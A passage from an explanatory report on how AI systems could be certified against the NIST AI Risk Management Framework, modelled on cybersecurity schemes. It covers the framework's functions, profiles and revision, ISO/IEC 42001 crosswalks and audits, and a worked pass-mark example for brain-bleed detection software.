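# Certifying AI systems against the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, on the model of cybersecurity certification

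## What certification means and what the NIST AI framework contains

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence, written for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency, published version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST does not certify anyone against it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), a comparison of three AI governance texts, lists its status as "Voluntary guidance; no certification". A company that advertises certification against the AI RMF is therefore referring either to a scheme that another body has built on the framework or to a certificate for a different standard whose items someone has matched to the framework's. This report is about those schemes.

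People want such schemes because they have to rely on AI systems they cannot inspect. A hospital that buys diagnostic software, for example, seldom has the staff or access to test the maker's claims. Buyers of computer services faced the same problem with security much earlier, and certification developed as one answer. The best-known results are ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security management; SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service provider's controls over customer data; and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the US Department of Defense's scheme for its contractors.

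### The parts of a certification scheme

Organic eggs sold in American supermarkets are certified under a scheme owned by the US Department of Agriculture. A scheme owner writes the rules and decides who may assess against them. The rules are called the scheme's requirements, and for organic eggs they include outdoor access for the hens and limits on what they may eat. A farmer who wants the label applies to a certifying agent, usually a private company or a state agency, which sends an inspector to read the feed receipts and walk through the barns. The inspector is the assessor, the person or firm that examines the evidence.

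Before any of this happens, the department checks the certifying agent and accredits it, which means formally recognizing that a certification body is competent and impartial. If the farm's evidence holds up, the agent issues the certificate, and the farmer may print the label on the carton. The user of the certificate is the shopper, who has never seen the farm.

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation, process or product meets stated requirements. It can fail at any stage. An honest inspector may apply weak rules, and good rules achieve little if the scheme owner lets anyone inspect. A certified farm may also change its practice the week after the inspector's visit.

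The organization that writes a set of requirements does not have to issue the certificates. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which co-publishes ISO/IEC 27001, certifies nobody. Private certification companies do, under the supervision of national accreditation bodies. NIST also issues no certificates, but the AI RMF differs from ISO/IEC 27001 in that NIST has not rewritten it as requirements, decided who may assess against it, or arranged for anyone to accredit the assessors. Any firm can act as scheme owner and take on these tasks, and the worth of its certificate then depends on how well it does them.

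An attestation is a formal statement that claims are true. A company can make one about itself, which is called self-attestation, or an auditor can make one in the form of an opinion. SOC 2 is an auditor's attestation. An accountant examines the company's description of its controls and gives an opinion on them. A control is a specific safeguard whose presence an assessor can check. People in the trade often say "SOC 2 certified", but the document is a report containing the auditor's opinion, and careful buyers read it to see which controls it covers and what exceptions the auditor noted.

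The other confusion is over what the certificate covers. The organic label mostly covers a process: the inspector checks how the farm keeps its hens, but usually nobody tests the eggs. The safety mark on an electric kettle covers a product, because a laboratory has tested samples of that model. A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, or for ISO/IEC 42001, its newer counterpart for AI management systems, covers an organisation. According to Dhiman, ISO/IEC 42001 deals with how an entity sets up, runs and improves its AI governance, and leaves it to context, contract or law to define which risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore hold such a certificate legitimately and still release a bad chatbot.

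Training companies also certify people, through courses with names such as "NIST AI RMF certification". The certificate shows that a student passed an examination and knows the material, and NIST does not issue it. It provides no information about the AI systems of the student's employer, so a staff member's certificate is not proof that a supplier's product follows the framework.

### What is in the AI RMF

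Congress asked for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST issued a request for information on 29 July 2021 and held its first workshop that October. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), published in December, scheduled a first draft for early 2022 and version 1.0 for early 2023. NIST kept to this timetable and released the framework on 26 January 2023. According to the launch announcement, it had worked on the text for 18 months and received about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts from more than 240 organisations.

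That origin explains much about how the framework is written. The executive summary of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) describes it as voluntary, "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", and meant for organisations of every size. Because a bank and a two-person start-up should both be able to use it, its wording cannot be very specific about either.

NIST defines an AI system as any engineered or machine-based system that pursues set objectives by producing outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that affect physical or virtual environments. This covers a credit-scoring formula as well as a chatbot. NIST gives two reasons for treating such systems separately from ordinary software. The data behind them can change over time, sometimes suddenly, and alter their behavior in ways that are hard to understand. They are also "socio-technical", meaning that their risks depend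 on who operates them, for what purpose and on whom, as well as on the code.

The framework has two parts. Part 1 is about how to think about AI risk, and it sets out seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable: it does what it is meant to do, and keeps doing it;
- safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attack and recovers from failure;
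- accountable and transparent: people can find out about the system, and somebody answers for it;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
- privacy-enhanced: it protects personal information;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST sets no passing mark for any of the seven characteristics, and they can conflict. A lender that removes ethnicity from its records to protect applicants' privacy will find it harder to check whether its scoring model treats ethnic groups alike. The framework leaves the organisation to decide how to balance them.

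Part 2 is what NIST calls the Core, which would-be certifiers work from. It divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers building a culture of risk management in the organisation through policies, responsibilities and training. Map establishes the context of a particular system and identifies its risks. Measure covers analysing and testing those risks. Manage covers deciding which of them to deal with first, and acting on them.

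Suppose the lender wants to use its scoring model on loan applications. Under Govern, it would decide who may approve such a model and who is accountable for it afterwards. Under Map, staff would write down what the model is for, whose applications it will score, and whom its errors could harm. Under Measure, they would compare error rates across groups of applicants and watch for drift as the economy changes. If they found that the model underrates people with short credit histories, they would decide under Manage whether to retrain it, send those cases to a human, or drop it.

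According to NIST, Govern applies across all of an organisation's risk management, while Map, Measure and Manage can apply to specific systems at specific stages of their life. A scheme built mainly on Govern would therefore certify an organisation, and one built on the other functions could try to certify a single AI system. A scheme owner has to choose between the two, and a buyer has to find out which it chose, because "certified against the AI RMF" could describe either.

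Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories, the framework's smallest units. An anonymous reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* (2026), counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each category and subcategory describes an outcome the organisation should achieve. The first category, Govern 1, calls for policies, processes and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risk that are "in place, transparent, and implemented effectively". This wording appears in Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025), a table that pairs the framework's items with a private catalogue of controls.

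An assessor could confirm in an afternoon that a policy is in place. They would have to use judgement to decide whether it is transparent and whether people carry it out effectively, and two competent assessors might well disagree. A control would be narrower, such as a requirement that the board has approved a written AI policy within the past twelve months.

Several companion documents, voluntary like the framework itself, help put it into practice. The Playbook, released the same day as the framework, suggests ways to achieve its outcomes. NIST has also published a roadmap of further work and a set of crosswalks, which are tables that match the framework's items to those of other documents.

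### Profiles

A profile adapts the framework's general outcomes to one sector, one technology or one organisation's system. The *NIST AI RMF Profile Template*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), advises writers to state the system's key capabilities, its expected conditions of use and what is out of scope. It also distinguishes a current profile, which records the present state of risk and the measures already in place, from a target profile, which describes the state the organisation wants to reach. The gap between the two amounts to a work plan. A current profile is a useful starting document for an assessor, though it is the company's own account of itself.

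The most substantial profile so far is the one for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. NIST released it on 26 July 2024. Dhiman counts more than two hundred suggested actions in it, all of which refer back to the four functions. The profile names twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

- access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
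- confabulation, the confident statement of falsehoods;
- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias;
- human-AI configuration, which is about how people work with a system and includes trusting it too much;
- information integrity, the risk of false or misleading material at scale;
- information security;
- intellectual property;
- obscene or degrading content;
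- value chain and component integration, the risks that come with other firms' models and data.

This list comes closer than the Core to something an assessor could use, because a firm can at least show whether it has tested for each risk. But the actions are still suggestions, and an organisation may choose the ones that suit its goals.

A profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. On 7 April 2026, *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out NIST's plan to cover AI in the information technology, operational technology and industrial control systems that such infrastructure depends on. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates US voluntary standards, gave examples of what the profile might include, such as digital twins (live computer models) for running critical data centres in an emergency and optimisation systems that "degrade gracefully" in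 bad conditions while alerting their human supervisors (ANSI, 2026). Anyone can join a community that comments on drafts. The concept note contains nothing for certifiers to assess against, but a finished profile might give them firmer material than the general framework does, because operators of power grids and water systems already follow detailed safety rules.

### Status and revision

The OECD's policy database entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework as non-binding and voluntary. Changes of government have not changed its text so far. Dhiman notes that in January 2025 President Trump's administration rescinded the 2023 executive order that had promoted the framework, but that the framework stayed in force as NIST guidance. He also finds that US agencies and purchasing offices increasingly treat it as an expected baseline, even though it is voluntary.

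NIST was revising version 1.0 in June 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and in August its resource centre still described the new version as in progress. One planned change is public, because the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

It is hard to say how deep those cuts will go. Passages such as the 2023 text's reference to technology that is "equitable and accountable" are obvious candidates for removal. Fairness, with harmful bias managed, is one of the seven characteristics, and NIST could keep it under a narrower description or rework it. The generative AI profile relates even more closely to the three subjects, with entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts, but the instruction as NIST reports it mentions only the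 framework. It is also unclear how far the revision will address technical change. Dhiman sees a widening gap between the existing frameworks and AI agents, which use tools and act with some autonomy, and he mentions outside proposals for an agent profile.

As far as news coverage shows, NIST had published neither the revised framework nor a draft of the infrastructure profile by early December 2026. Its long-standing topic page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework and the concept note under their old names after an update on 30 September.

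The new title comes from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to alter earlier documents, so version 1.0 keeps its name, though its successor may not. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) points out that federal vocabulary could diverge from the terms in industry standards, state laws and company compliance programmes.

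A certification scheme that cites subcategories by number depends on NIST keeping those numbers. A certificate or contract clause that refers to "the NIST AI RMF" without a version will become ambiguous when the new text appears. It is sensible to name version 1.0 and its date, and to decide in advance how long certificate holders will have to move to the next version.

### The Cybersecurity Framework as the model

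NIST's earlier Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), first published in 2014, is a similar document. It is voluntary, covers organisations of all sizes and sectors, and consists of outcomes grouped into functions, categories and subcategories. NIST issues no certificate for it either. MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* quotes the agency as saying the CSF is meant to provide "guidelines and a common language" for managing cybersecurity risk.

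The current version, CSF 2.0, dates from 2024. Its six functions are Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern is new in this version (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Seeks Input on Information Security Handbook Revision*, 2026), and the AI RMF had included a Govern function a year earlier. The other five follow the course of a security incident, from identifying what needs protection to restoring it afterward. The AI RMF isn't organized this way because much AI harm involves no intruder. A loan model that misjudges a group of applicants may be working exactly as built. For the same reason, cybersecurity assessment methods will suit some of the seven characteristics better than others. Security also has decades of testing practice behind it, while fairness and explainability have far less.

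NIST intends people to use the two frameworks together. It has circulated a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies the CSF's outcomes to securing AI systems and to using AI in defence. The consultancy KPMG (2026) reports that NIST sees the CSF, the AI RMF and the profile working side by side, and expects that regulators may come to use the profile, though voluntary, as a benchmark of diligence. NIST is also structuring other guidance around the CSF. The draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) links the CSF's six functions to the reporting of technology risk to senior management, and NIST is reorganising its security handbook for executives along the same lines.

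Despite this use, the CSF remains a tool for an organisation's own purposes. In August 2026 NIST issued a draft guide to analysing progress against the CSF with generative AI. One of its sample prompts has the AI system sort a company's policies into aligned, partially aligned, misaligned and not addressed, which is not far from what an assessor does. According to MeriTalk, however, the draft stresses that its examples are not assessment or assurance methodologies and that qualified people should review the AI's output. Companies that needed to prove their security to outsiders used ISO/IEC 27001 or SOC 2. When the Department of Defense wanted proof from its contractors, it based CMMC on separate NIST lists of security requirements rather than on the CSF's outcomes.

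## Turning the framework into requirements that can be audited

An assessor needs a requirement that a company can fail. Few of the AI RMF's subcategories meet that need, because they state outcomes and let the organisation decide how much to do, by what method and by when. For example, two hospitals might buy the same software for reading scans. One tries it on forty old images supplied by the vendor and writes a paragraph about the result. The other spends three months testing it on two thousand of its own patients' scans. Both can truthfully say that they measured the system's performance and documented the results. If the framework's wording is the whole test, both pass, and probably any other hospital would too.

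### Controls beneath outcomes

The CSF has the same difficulty. One of its outcomes is that an organisation authenticates its users, or checks that they are who they claim to be. An assessor can't judge much from this alone, since even a four-digit PIN is a kind of check. But NIST also maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls written mainly for federal computer systems. One control requires a system to limit the number of consecutive wrong passwords a user may enter within a given period, and to lock the account or delay the next attempt once the user reaches the limit. An assessor can test this by repeatedly entering wrong passwords.

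The catalogue leaves the number of attempts and the length of the period blank. NIST calls such blanks organisation-defined parameters. The control has no pass mark until a federal agency or a scheme owner fills them in, for example with five attempts in fifteen minutes.

NIST condensed the catalogue into a shorter list, SP 800-171, for private companies that hold sensitive government information. Its second revision contains 110 requirements, including the limit on failed log-ins, and CMMC takes most of its requirements from there. The catalogue and SP 800-171 each have a companion volume that sets out how assessors should check each item.

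A company can have a control in place without achieving the outcome it is meant to support. For example, a limit on wrong password attempts doesn't stop a thief who has bought the right password. Security specialists compensate by putting many controls under each outcome, and they have learned from decades of break-ins which ones matter.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, propose a similar arrangement for AI, with layers for law, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and metrics, and certification. In their fairness example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard turns this into specific requirements, a procedure sets out how to test each requirement, researchers build the tools for the tests, and a certificate records the result. They put the AI RMF in the standards layer next to ISO/IEC 42001 and say that this layer provides measurable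 criteria. That overstates what the AI RMF provides, since it contains very few measurements. Their criticism that the framework lacks the procedural detail needed for consistent use across sectors is better supported.

Some of the missing procedures exist elsewhere. Agarwal and Nene list ISO/IEC TS 4213, which gives methods for assessing how well machine-learning systems classify things, and an Indian telecommunications standard for assessing and rating fairness. A scheme owner could borrow from both. But neither came from NIST, and nobody has produced a full catalogue of AI controls for the AI RMF with standing close to that of SP 800-53.

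### MEASURE 2.3 from start to finish

The subcategory MEASURE 2.3 shows how much a scheme owner has to add. According to *Measure*, the part of NIST's online Playbook that covers the Measure function, an AI system's performance or assurance criteria should be "measured qualitatively or quantitatively and demonstrated for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)", and the measures should be documented.

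Almost every term in MEASURE 2.3 can be read loosely. "Qualitatively or quantitatively" lets an organisation submit a paragraph of opinion instead of a table of error rates. The organisation may also measure assurance criteria instead of performance, and NIST's example of an assurance criterion is the competency and experience of the people involved. Conditions "similar" to the deployment setting could mean the same hospital ward or only the same continent. The requirement also doesn't specify who must do the measuring, so the vendor may do it.

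The Playbook narrows this somewhat by suggesting nine actions for the subcategory. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, a digest of the Playbook's instructions by the privacy group EPIC, includes several of them: test in conditions that are not ideal, measure before deployment in conditions like those expected, and document how the test setting differs from the real one. NIST also mentions error measures such as false positive and false negative rates, and suggests that organisations document how much drift from baseline performance is acceptable. A certifier would need to know that limit, but NIST leaves it to the organisation to set.

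Suppose, then, that a scheme owner wants to certify the use of one product, software that examines head scans in emergency departments and moves suspected brain bleeds to the front of the radiologist's queue. An invented requirement might read:

> The hospital must test the software before first using it and before installing any new version. The test must use consecutive head scans from the hospital's own scanners, going back from the present until the sample contains 200 bleeds that two radiologists have confirmed. The software must flag at least 189 of the 200 bleeds, and may flag no more than one in ten of the scans without a bleed. A senior clinician outside the project team must sign the results and list every known difference between the test and normal use.

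Specifying the hospital's own scanners makes NIST's "conditions similar to deployment" concrete. The list of differences and the outside clinician both come from the Playbook. The clinician is included because another subcategory, MEASURE 1.3, calls for experts who were not the system's front-line developers to take part in assessments. The numbers are new and could not have been derived from the framework.

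The pass mark of 189 out of 200 is meant to limit how often weak software passes by luck. Suppose the scheme owner's medical advisers decide that software which misses more than one bleed in ten is not worth having. A pass mark of 180 would be too lax, because software that finds exactly 90 per cent of bleeds in the long run would reach it more than half the time. A mark of 189 allows at most 11 misses. If each bleed has the same chance *p* of detection, the probability of passing is the sum of C(200, *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*^(200 − *k*) for *k* from 0 to 11. With *p* at 0.90 the sum is about 0.017, so this software would pass about once in sixty tries.

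The test is strict enough that software with a true detection rate of 95 per cent would fail it about three times in ten. The scheme owner could reduce these failures by requiring more cases, but radiologists would have to read every extra scan, and their time is expensive.

The evidence would be the list of scans exported from the hospital's archive, the radiologists' readings (made before they saw the software's output), the software's log with its version number, and the signed report. To test it, the assessor could choose part of the period, compare the list with the archive to see whether anyone left out awkward cases, rerun fifty of the scans through the installed version, and recount the misses. A scan missing without a recorded reason or a log from a different version would be a failure.

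Even so, the audit requires a good deal of judgement. Radiologists disagree about faint bleeds, and someone has to decide what to do when the two readers differ. A small hospital might need several years of scans to collect 200 bleeds, and may have replaced its scanner in the meantime. If it borrows cases from a larger hospital to save time, the assessor has to judge whether the conditions are still similar. A sample of 200 may include only a handful of children, so the overall score would be almost no guide to how the software performs for them. The assessor also has to judge whether the list of known differences is honest, since a long list isn't necessarily an honest one.

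The requirement is also narrower than the subcategory, in the same way as the limit on wrong passwords. NIST explains under MEASURE 2.3 that tests on data sets cannot directly evaluate real-world risks, and it recommends engaging with affected communities and asking who is likely to be harmed. The test above would not detect whether radiologists grow careless with scans the software doesn't flag. A scheme owner could add a requirement for that, though it would probably be harder to write.

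### Private catalogues

HITRUST, a private American company that began in healthcare, does this drafting work commercially for cybersecurity. It owns a catalogue of requirements, confusingly also known as the CSF, which combines material from NIST, ISO and other sources. Outside firms assess a client against it, and HITRUST reviews their work and issues the certificate. A hospital can then ask its suppliers for that certificate instead of sending each one a long questionnaire. HITRUST has since extended its assessments to AI.

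The owner of a private scheme can make its requirements as specific as it likes and revise them without waiting for NIST. But the owner has to write those specifics itself, and a catalogue can look like a set of controls without having any more substance than the framework. For example, the Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue that maps its controls to the AI RMF, includes control AAT-10.12. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AAT-10.12—AI TEVV Comparable Deployment Settings*, it requires that "mechanisms exist" to evaluate performance or assurance criteria for conditions similar to deployment settings.

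This control repeats MEASURE 2.3 with a new control number and a weight of 5. If anything, it is easier to satisfy, since the company needs only a mechanism for evaluating, whatever the evaluation finds. A company that adopts the catalogue can add its own figures, but then the certificate is only as demanding as the figures it chose. Buyers comparing private schemes could start by checking whether the control that corresponds to MEASURE 2.3 contains a figure, or at least a rule for setting one.

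### ISO/IEC 42001 and the crosswalk

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, consists of requirements, so accredited bodies can certify against it as written. Its mandatory clauses, 4 to 10, require an organisation to define the context and scope of its AI management system, give its leaders responsibility for it, plan (including a risk assessment), supply resources and competent staff, carry out the plan, evaluate how well the system works, and improve it. These steps follow the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, as do those in ISO/IEC 27001.

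Annex A adds thirty-eight controls under nine objectives, on subjects such as data, the life cycle of AI systems, and suppliers. The organisation records in a Statement of Applicability which controls it applies and why it has left out the rest. Annex B gives guidance on putting the controls into practice, Annex C lists sources of risk such as model drift, and Annex D covers use in particular sectors. Dhiman explains that the organisation must also carry out an impact assessment where a system could have a high impact on individuals, groups or society. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42005, covers these assessments in detail.

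An auditor can fail a company on requirements like these, for example because it has no risk assessment or dropped a control without giving a reason. But the auditor is checking a management system. For the scan-reading software, that means checking whether the vendor has a procedure for testing each new version before release, and whether staff followed it. If the procedure allows the release of software that finds 150 of 200 bleeds, the auditor may think that figure is too low, but the standard doesn't set a minimum.

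A company that holds this certificate often wants credit for the AI RMF as well, and usually claims it through a crosswalk. Consultants have produced many crosswalks besides NIST's own. Dhiman's version matches the clauses on context and leadership to Govern, the risk assessment in clause 6.1 to Map and Measure, and the clauses on evaluation and improvement to Manage.

This lets a company collect its evidence once. Dhiman works through the example of an imaging tool much like the one above, adding the EU's AI Act as a third text. Clinical validation, robustness tests and security hardening provide one set of evidence for all three. He recommends building the ISO management system first, using the NIST functions to analyse risk within it, and treating the Act's obligations as a legal minimum.

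His main argument, however, is that crosswalks flatten differences that no mapping can remove. Some of them are visible when his descriptions of the three texts stand side by side:

| | What it governs | How it treats risk | What evidence results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | The management of risk over an AI system's life | As something to measure in context, repeatedly | The organisation's own records and self-attestation |
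| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's management system | As an organisational matter, with impact assessments for systems | A certificate, a Statement of Applicability and an audit trail |
| EU AI Act | AI systems, and the firms that supply or use them | As fixed tiers, which depend mainly on intended purpose | A conformity assessment and technical documentation |

A control that satisfies ISO/IEC 42001 for the whole company does not automatically satisfy a duty that applies to one system. The vendor may have an excellent company-wide policy on data quality and still have trained this product on scans from a single make of scanner. The correspondence is also many-to-many, which a table that pairs items one to one hides. For example, one NIST activity may need both a company policy and a record for the particular system before it satisfies the other two texts.

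The three texts can also lead to different verdicts on the same product. The imaging tool is high-risk under EU law because of its purpose, even if careful measurement following the AI RMF finds little remaining risk. Dhiman wants companies to record each verdict separately, without averaging them or letting a low risk measurement replace the legal category.

The legal status differs too, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a product complies with the EU AI Act. Under Article 40, conformity with a harmonised standard will create a legal presumption of compliance, but only once the EU has adopted such standards for AI. Dhiman warns that treating a voluntary certificate as proof in the meantime could have liability consequences. The Act's duties for AI inside products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028.

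Dhiman is a single practitioner, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet tried his combined scheme in the field. His tables are also coarser than some of those he criticises, because they match whole functions with whole clauses. They fold MEASURE 2.3 into "Map & Measure" and so lose its one distinctive demand, that the test conditions should resemble the conditions of use. This loss of detail rather supports his point. Someone who learns that a company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and that a crosswalk links the standard to MEASURE 2.3, still does not know whether anyone tested the product in conditions like their own.

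Better crosswalks show how closely items match. The Secure Controls Framework's table uses set theory to label each pair of items as equal, one containing the other, or overlapping. A buyer who sees "overlaps" then knows to ask about the part that isn't covered. A certifier who wanted to cover the AI RMF through ISO/IEC 42001 would have to go through the pairs that only overlap and write extra requirements for what the standard misses.

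### NIST's security drafts

NIST is doing some of this drafting itself, but only for security. In *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, it announced that feedback from workshop participants during its work on the Cyber AI Profile had led it to plan "implementation-focused guidelines", which it decided to write as overlays. An overlay is a selection of controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue, adapted to a particular technology or use, so an agency that already applies the catalogue can add the overlay to its existing controls.

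NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays: for organisations that use generative AI assistants, for those that use or fine-tune predictive AI, for single AI agents, for groups of agents, and for AI developers. The overlays would protect things that ordinary security controls were not written to cover, such as training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). For developers, NIST (2025) plans to match the SP 800-53 controls with its guidance on secure AI development and its draft on preventing misuse of powerful models.

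Progress has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed at the time to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it released only an annotated outline for the predictive AI overlay, as a discussion draft with comments open until 13 February. In early December 2026 the project page listed nothing newer except a change of name. The overlays had been "for Securing AI Systems" until 20 October, when NIST changed the title to bring it into line with the executive order on super intelligence.

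The Cyber AI Profile is further along. Its preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), came out on 16 December 2025. It covers securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and attacks that use AI, which Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* lists as the third focus area. According to NIST, participants at a workshop the following month raised the need for consistent terms and asked how stable the profile would remain over time. Working sessions in April and May dealt with its technical content and usability. In mid-November the page for what is now NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments".

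The overlays matter more for certification than the profile does. The profile adds considerations to CSF outcomes, so an assessor who tried to audit it would have the same trouble as with MEASURE 2.3. The overlays will consist of controls, and assessment procedures already exist for the original controls. NIST intends the overlays to be voluntary, and organisations may use whichever suggestions apply to them, but a scheme owner could make a fixed set compulsory, as the Department of Defense did with SP 800-171.

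Even a finished set of overlays would leave most of the AI RMF without auditable requirements. The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Software that misses one bleed in four could satisfy every control if it were protected from theft and tampering. Of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, "secure and resilient" would gain auditable requirements and "privacy-enhanced" might gain some, but validity and fairness would gain none.

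### Documentation and the decision to deploy

Some critics think the whole approach has the wrong aim. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) points out that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. The framework yields "risk narratives and mitigation plans, but not a deployment license". Aviation regulators, by contrast, issue airworthiness certificates as well as asking airlines to map their risks. Saparning makes the same complaint about ISO standards, which in his view establish whether a company followed the right procedures but not whether a particular system may run in a particular place.

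His alternative is to score each deployment, which he defines as the model together with its data, the actions it can take, its human supervision, its shutdown controls and its intended use. Assessors would rate the deployment from 0 to 100 on five criteria: risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, control, and auditability. Each country and sector would set thresholds, and a deployment that failed any one of them would be refused. Where human safety is at stake, the lower end of the confidence interval would also have to clear the threshold. The pass mark of 189 bleeds is based on the same reasoning, that a good average is not enough if luck could explain it.

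The decision rule is clear, but its inputs are poorly defined. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so the rule works only if the scale is reversed and a high score means low risk. More seriously, he relies on standardised test suites that would turn evidence into scores. One can write such a test for detecting bleeds, but there is no accepted way to give a system 74 out of 100 for alignment. Two laboratories would calculate that number differently, so setting a precise threshold on it gives a hospital little protection.

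He also slightly overstates what the framework lacks. The first subcategory of NIST's *Manage* function requires an organisation to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether "its development or deployment should proceed". A safety subcategory of the *Measure* function requires the organisation to demonstrate that the remaining risk does not exceed its risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely. The framework therefore requires a decision but sets no standard for making it, because NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance". A company with a high risk tolerance can follow every step and deploy a system that a more cautious company would scrap.

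That gap resembles the blank in the control on wrong passwords, and a profile could fill it. NIST prescribes no template for profiles, so one can contain pass marks. A profile for bleed-detection software in emergency departments could include the requirement set out above, a limit on false alarms and a rule for switching the software off. An assessor could then report that the software met the conditions for that use, which is close to the licence Saparning wants.

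The planned critical infrastructure profile may help somewhat, since Sheh and Stanley want it to highlight measurable steps and address needs such as fail-safe operation. They do not promise thresholds, which would be hard to set in a profile that covers every critical infrastructure sector.

NIST defines a profile as reflecting the user's own risk tolerance, so a vendor could write one for its own product and set thresholds that the product easily meets. For certification, the thresholds have to come from someone else, such as a regulator, a professional body or the scheme owner. NIST similarly suggests that organisations follow the risk tolerances set by regulators, sectors or professions where these exist.

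Outsiders still need a basis for their number. The natural basis is how well people do the job without the software, but NIST notes that such human baselines are difficult to systematise because AI systems carry out different tasks and perform them differently from people. The scan reader is an easy case because a hospital can look up how long patients with bleeds waited before it began using the software, but many uses have no such record.

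Pass marks are hardest to set for general-purpose assistants. *Measure 2*, from myctrl.tools, lists four actions that the generative AI profile adds under MEASURE 2.3, such as considering a model's benchmark results before fine-tuning it and using a purpose-built environment for testing. None of them includes a pass mark, and it is hard to see what one would apply to, because the same model may draft letters for a law firm and answer patients' questions for a clinic. "Conditions similar to deployment" means something different for each customer, so each use would need its own profile, test and threshold. Certificates with pass marks are therefore likely to come first for products with a single job, and companies that build on general models will have to do much of the testing themselves.

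## How an assessment is done and who checks the assessor

The best-established audit procedure for AI is the one for ISO/IEC 42001. It follows ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, so a company that already holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will recognise most of the steps.

### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit from application to renewal

To get a certificate, the vendor of the scan-reading software first proposes a scope, meaning the part of the company and the AI activities that the certificate will cover. The scope could include everything the vendor does, or only the team that builds the scan reader, leaving out the chatbot on its sales pages. A narrow scope is legitimate and cheaper, but a hospital has to read the scope on the certificate to see whether it includes the product on offer. The certification body then works out how many days the audit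 will take, based on the number of staff and sites and the complexity of the systems, and checks that it has auditors who understand the work.

Stage 1 of the audit is mostly a document review to find out whether the vendor is ready for the next stage. The auditor reads the AI policy, the risk and impact assessments and the Statement of Applicability, and checks whether the vendor has carried out an internal audit and whether its managers have reviewed the results. If the vendor has never audited itself, the auditor will usually postpone the next stage, because three days on site would only confirm a known gap.

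Stage 2 takes place at the vendor's offices, although auditors can do some of it by video. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and compares what they do with what the documents describe. The auditor doesn't have time to check everything, so they take samples. If the vendor's procedure requires a test before each release, the auditor picks some releases and asks for the test records.

How much this catches depends on the sample size. Suppose the vendor released thirty versions in the past year and skipped the test for three of them. An auditor who picks six versions at random will miss all three with probability (24 × 23 × 22) / (30 × 29 × 28), or about one half. With fifteen versions the probability falls to about one in nine, but the checking takes two and a half times as long. In practice auditors improve their chances of finding a skipped test by choosing releases that look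 risky, such as one that went out the day before a trade fair.

Sampling also relies on the vendor's own records, so an invented test report would probably pass unless it contradicted something else the auditor saw, such as a log showing that the test machine was off that week.

The auditor then writes up the findings. A major nonconformity is a failure that puts the whole management system's results in doubt, such as a release procedure that nobody follows. A minor one is a lapse in a system that otherwise works, such as one unsigned report. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors must not suggest how the client should fix a problem, because they might have to check their own advice the following year.

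Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit reads the file and decides whether to issue the certificate. Before that, the vendor must correct any major nonconformity and the certification body must verify the correction. If this takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the vendor has to go through stage 2 again. For minor nonconformities, the vendor only needs a plan for correcting them that the certification body accepts.

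The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns for a surveillance audit at least once a year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. These audits are shorter and cover only part of the system, but they always include complaints, internal audits and the corrections the vendor promised at the previous audit. Before the certificate expires, the auditors review the whole system again for renewal. If the vendor stops meeting the requirements, the certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

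### Who checks the certification body

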